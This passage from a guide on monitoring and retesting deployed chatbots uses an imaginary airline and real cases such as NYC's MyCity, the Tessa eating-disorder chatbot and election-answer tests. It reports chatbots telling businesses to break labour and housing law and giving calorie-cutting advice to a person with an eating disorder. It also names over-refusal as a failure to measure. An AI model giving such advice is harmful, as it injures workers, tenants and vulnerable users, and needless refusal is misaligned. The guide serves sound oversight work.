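| Nolla | Start and renew topical acne drugs | 100 patients | 500 patients, then weekly samples | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

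Utah has also approved August AI for routine renewals and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercise plans. Neither had begun by 8 October 2026. As of December 2026, Nolla is in the third month of a term that ends on 5 October 2027. Doctronic's initial 12 months ended in October 2026, and it can continue under the agreement only if the office grants an extension. The office's published answers do not include a decision. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began, so its published results come from a period when a doctor had to approve each of the AI's prescriptions.

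## Monitoring after launch and testing again after changes

Once people review only a sample of answers, as in the monthly checks planned in Utah, most wrong answers reach users without anyone else reading them. Users also ask new questions, the documents change and the supplier may replace the model, so the pre-launch score gradually becomes less informative. The University of Notre Dame warns its staff that a neglected chatbot keeps answering, "just increasingly wrongly".

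### What to record

The imaginary airline should save each conversation in full, along with the version of the model, its instructions and settings, the passages the search retrieved, the guardrails' decisions and any action the chatbot took. If a customer gets a wrong fare answer, the retrieved passages show whether the search found the wrong page or the model misread the right one. The airline should also keep blocked drafts and unanswered questions to measure over-refusal.

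Customers often discover a mistake weeks later, so the airline has to link the record to what happened next. If it rejects a refund claim, staff should be able to check whether the chatbot told the customer to apply. These records will contain booking numbers and sometimes medical details, so the airline also has to mask what reviewers don't need, restrict access and set a deletion date.

### Which conversations to review

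If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, a random sample of n conversations has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of containing at least one example.

| Conversations reviewed | Failure in 1% | Failure in 0.1% | Failure in 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The reviewers also have to recognise the failure. If they notice only 80% of wrong answers, reviewing 100 conversations gives them a 55% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations, instead of 63%.

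If reviewers check a 5% sample, customers will have received twenty wrong answers, on average, by the time reviewers see the first one. This average doesn't depend on how rare the failure is, but rarer failures take longer to find. The airline has 20,000 fare conversations a month, so twenty wrong answers take a month to occur if the failure rate is 0.1% and ten months if it is 0.01%.

Random sampling is therefore too slow to catch serious failures, so the airline also needs to flag suspicious conversations. Useful signs include a complaint, a thumbs-down, a customer who asks the same thing three times, and a low score from an LLM judge. The airline can also flag whole topics. About 500 conversations a month mention medical oxygen, so staff can check that every one of those customers got the approved template. The Government Digital Service monitors GOV.UK Chat in a similar way.

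The airline still needs the random sample to estimate how many failures the flags miss, as it did with the LLM judge. Suppose it flags 400 of its 20,000 fare conversations and reviewers find 60 wrong answers among them. They then read a random 500 of the other 19,600 and find two more. That rate suggests about 78 wrong answers among all the unflagged conversations, so the estimated total is 138, or 0.7%, and the flags caught fewer than half. Counting only the flagged failures would give 0.3%, while pooling everything the reviewers read would give 62 in 900, or 6.9%. The estimate of 78 is rough, since two failures in 500 are compatible with as many as 246 among the unflagged conversations.

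Notre Dame has staff read the logs weekly for the first month and monthly after that, and check links and dates each quarter. This suits a university office, but the airline's chatbot has a million conversations a month, so the airline should have someone review flagged cases daily.

### Stop rules and the fallback

A stop rule is useful only if someone can apply it quickly. It has to name a person who can act without calling a meeting, and it should switch off as little of the service as is safe.

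| Trigger | What the airline switches off | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| One free-text answer about medical oxygen, which should have come from a template | Free-text answers on all medical topics, within 15 minutes | Engineers have found the cause, and 299 new medical questions all get the right template |
| Four wrong fare answers in a month's random sample of 1,000 | Free-text fare answers, the same day | The chatbot passes the original fare test on fresh questions |
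| A guardrail stops responding | Every function that depends on it, automatically | The guardrail again blocks a set of test inputs |

The fare trigger of four wrong answers in a monthly sample of 1,000 is a compromise between missing a rise in failures and stopping the chatbot needlessly. At the airline's 0.1% limit, a sample contains one wrong answer on average and four or more in about 2% of months, so the chance of a needless stop in a year is about 20%. If the failure rate rose to 0.5%, the trigger would catch it in the first month 74% of the time. Lowering the trigger to two wrong answers would raise that to 96%, but it would also stop an acceptable chatbot in about one month out of four.

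Suppose an airline switches off its chatbot, a quarter of the users phone instead, and each call takes six minutes. Switching off only the fare answers would add about 17 hours of calls a day, which a few extra staff could handle, but switching off the whole chatbot would add about 830 hours, or more than 100 employees' work. An airline that hasn't planned for these calls will be tempted to leave a faulty chatbot running.

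The airline should rehearse stopping the model before launch and at least once a year. Staff trigger the stop at an inconvenient hour, measure how long it takes, and check what happens to customers in the middle of a conversation. They also read the templates that replace the model's answers, which may be out of date because nobody has used them for months. If the fallback is the previous version of the model, they need to confirm that the supplier still offers it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

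### MyCity: 22 months after the first warning

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions. On 29 March 2024 journalists reported that it was telling owners to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Kevin Kim, the city's small business commissioner, had said "That can't happen to government" when he mentioned the Air Canada case at a public event that month.

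Mayor Eric Adams decided to keep the chatbot online while staff fixed it. The city added a notice telling people not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. Adams's chief adviser compared it with the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that was unreliable at first but improved. NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, who called the decision "reckless and irresponsible".

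The MapQuest argument is partly right, because real questions do expose faults that testers miss, and the city did improve some answers. But staff could have collected those questions while showing users only links to official pages. A wrong answer about tips or vouchers would also have hurt workers and tenants most, and they had never seen the chatbot or its notice.

A suitable stop rule would have switched off a topic once staff confirmed a single answer telling a business to violate the rights of workers, tenants or customers. It would have applied on the day of the first report. Journalists choose their questions, so their findings don't give an error rate, but the rule doesn't depend on one. Users asking about labour or housing would have been sent to approved pages, while the chatbot continued to answer other questions, such as how to apply for a licence.

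New York City expanded its chatbot in March 2025 to cover government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that in 2025 the chatbot refused a question about business waste, then answered it in detail when auditors repeated it. It helped with the wording "5 year old kid" but not "kid 5 year old", a difference that could disadvantage people who are still learning English. As evidence of its testing, the technology office gave the auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023, before the expansion.

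The office said the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors found that the office had used the wrong denominator, and that accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7% when they counted all the questions people had asked. The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The office divided the negative ratings by all answers and got about 2%, while the auditors divided them by rated answers and got 71%. Neither figure is an error rate, because the office counted unrated answers as if users had approved of them and the auditors counted only the 3% of answers that users rated. Reviewing a random sample of 300 conversations would have been more informative than either calculation.

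The city closed the chatbot because of its cost. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, more than 22 months after the first report. The city hasn't abandoned the technology, and City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes calls both to expand its use and to restrict it.

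### Tessa: evidence for a different chatbot

MyCity lacked good evidence from the start. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, had a successful randomised trial, but Cass, the company that ran it, then changed the software. Psychologists had built Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot Tessa or join a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations more in the Tessa group than in the waiting-list group, a small effect. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high in the Tessa group. The researchers found no difference between the groups in depression or anxiety.

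Tessa's replies in the trial came from scripts, and software judged the tone of a user's comment to help choose among them. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this software meant Tessa was never truly rule-based. It cites an exchange in which a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their "great qualities". But that reply was scripted, and Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* that they used the tone software to prevent such mismatches. Another script congratulated a user who gave "Don't eat" as their healthy eating goal.

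The team found these faults by reading transcripts every month. Over six months, seven reviewers went through more than 150,000 messages in at most 60 hours, or over 40 a minute. They could probably read this fast because they already knew Tessa's lines. After many corrections, they found only minor errors in the last 26,305 user comments. Changes also caused new faults, such as when the team added a reminder message and some users could no longer unsubscribe. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing even a finished program regularly.

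In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies to Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. In a short conversation, Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. The parties still disagree about how this happened.

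| Question | Cass | NEDA or the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did NEDA know that Tessa could generate replies? | The feature was part of NEDA's contract | NEDA was never told and would not have approved it |
| Where did advice about "healthy" snacks, which an outside expert reported in October 2022, come from? | Tessa's scripts | The researchers deny writing it |
| Did a generated reply cause a problem earlier in 2023? | Yes. NEDA reported it and Cass fixed it | NEDA's chief executive doesn't know which incident Cass means |

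Both accounts of the earlier incident could be true, because NEDA's staff could have reported a bad reply without knowing that a model had written it. Cass declined to give details, citing its privacy policy. An organisation that hires a supplier should therefore have a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of every change and access to incident records.

Cass had safeguards. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, said in an account in the AI Incident Database that Tessa drew only on authoritative sources and added disclaimers. The weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. These measures address false statements, but many doctors might give the same advice to other patients, and it was harmful here because of who was reading it.

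The trial could not have predicted this failure, because it tested a fixed set of replies and the reply that failed did not yet exist. The trial also did not cover users like Maxwell. The developers had designed Tessa for women who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one, and they referred those who screened positive to other help. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and move towards Tessa as a resource for "individuals and families". Even the scripted version would have needed a new test for that wider group.

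NEDA stopped the chatbot quickly, but it was already closing the human service that could have been a fallback. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes a newer chatbot that avoids the problem of generated advice because it has stayed rule-based.

### Which changes need which tests

The airline can decide before launch how much testing each kind of change requires.

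| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any behaviour may change | All of them, including consistency, over-refusal and prompt injection |
| New instructions to the model | Answers become too agreeable, too cautious or incomplete | The full automated set, with people reading a sample of the answers that changed |
| New documents | The search finds the wrong page, even on old topics | Questions on the new pages and on related ones; injection tests if outsiders wrote the documents |
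| New tool | The chatbot takes a harmful action | Every limit on damage, alone and combined with the others |
| New user group or language | Old questions and definitions of harm no longer fit | A new set of questions, with graders who know the group |

A retest is more informative if the old and new versions answer the same questions. Suppose the old version gets 20 out of 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 29 wrong. With separate sets of questions, luck alone would produce a gap this large more than 10% of the time. With the same questions, the airline can look at only those where the result changed. If 12 answers became wrong and three became right, and each change was equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 12 out of 15 being for the worse is:

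[C(15, 12) + C(15, 13) + C(15, 14) + C(15, 15)] ÷ 2^15 = 576 ÷ 32,768, or about 1.8%

This is good evidence that the new version is worse. Some answers will change by chance even when the software doesn't, so the airline should also run the old version twice to see how many do.

Small edits may be too frequent for a full test each time. The airline could run a few hundred questions automatically after every edit and repeat the full test once a year, as Notre Dame recommends, or sooner if edits accumulate. It should also ask the live service a fixed set of questions every day, because a supplier may change something without announcing it.

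### Testing the version that users get

A test that leaves out part of the service can also mislead, even when nothing has changed. In October 2026 a nonprofit tested how seven AI services answered questions about the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

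Readers need to know which version of each service the researchers tested to interpret these rates. A company's consumer website can include safeguards that its developer interface lacks. The nonprofit's summary lists the seven services but does not specify whether the researchers used the consumer websites or the developer interfaces.

The route by which users reach Claude could affect the results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a banner on its consumer site, Claude.ai, that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The site also gives Claude standing instructions, and Claude can search the web when that function is on. In Anthropic's tests, two earlier models searched in 92% and 95% of cases when asked about the midterms. Without a search, a model may repeat last year's deadline, though searching doesn't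 guarantee a correct answer. The banner helps voters but doesn't correct errors in Claude's answer.

A test that mixed the two routes could hide a large difference between them. For example, if half of a model's answers came from each route, error rates of 50% and 17% would average about one in three. Testers can put the same questions through both routes on the same day and publish the two error rates separately.

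Other findings suggest that the problem goes beyond one company's settings. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could seriously mislead voters. Two answers from the chatbot Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

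For voters who use Claude.ai, results from that site matter most. The airline accesses its model through a developer interface, so it shouldn't rely on a good score from Claude.ai. Critics also shouldn't judge Claude.ai by tests of the model alone.

The airline should therefore run its final tests through its own website, as a customer would, and check in the logs that the model version, instructions, documents and guardrails are the ones it approved. Afterwards, it can regularly send the live service a harmless test message that each guardrail should block. If it sends one message a day, a guardrail could be off for about 33,000 conversations before anyone noticed, compared with about 1,400 if it sends one an hour.
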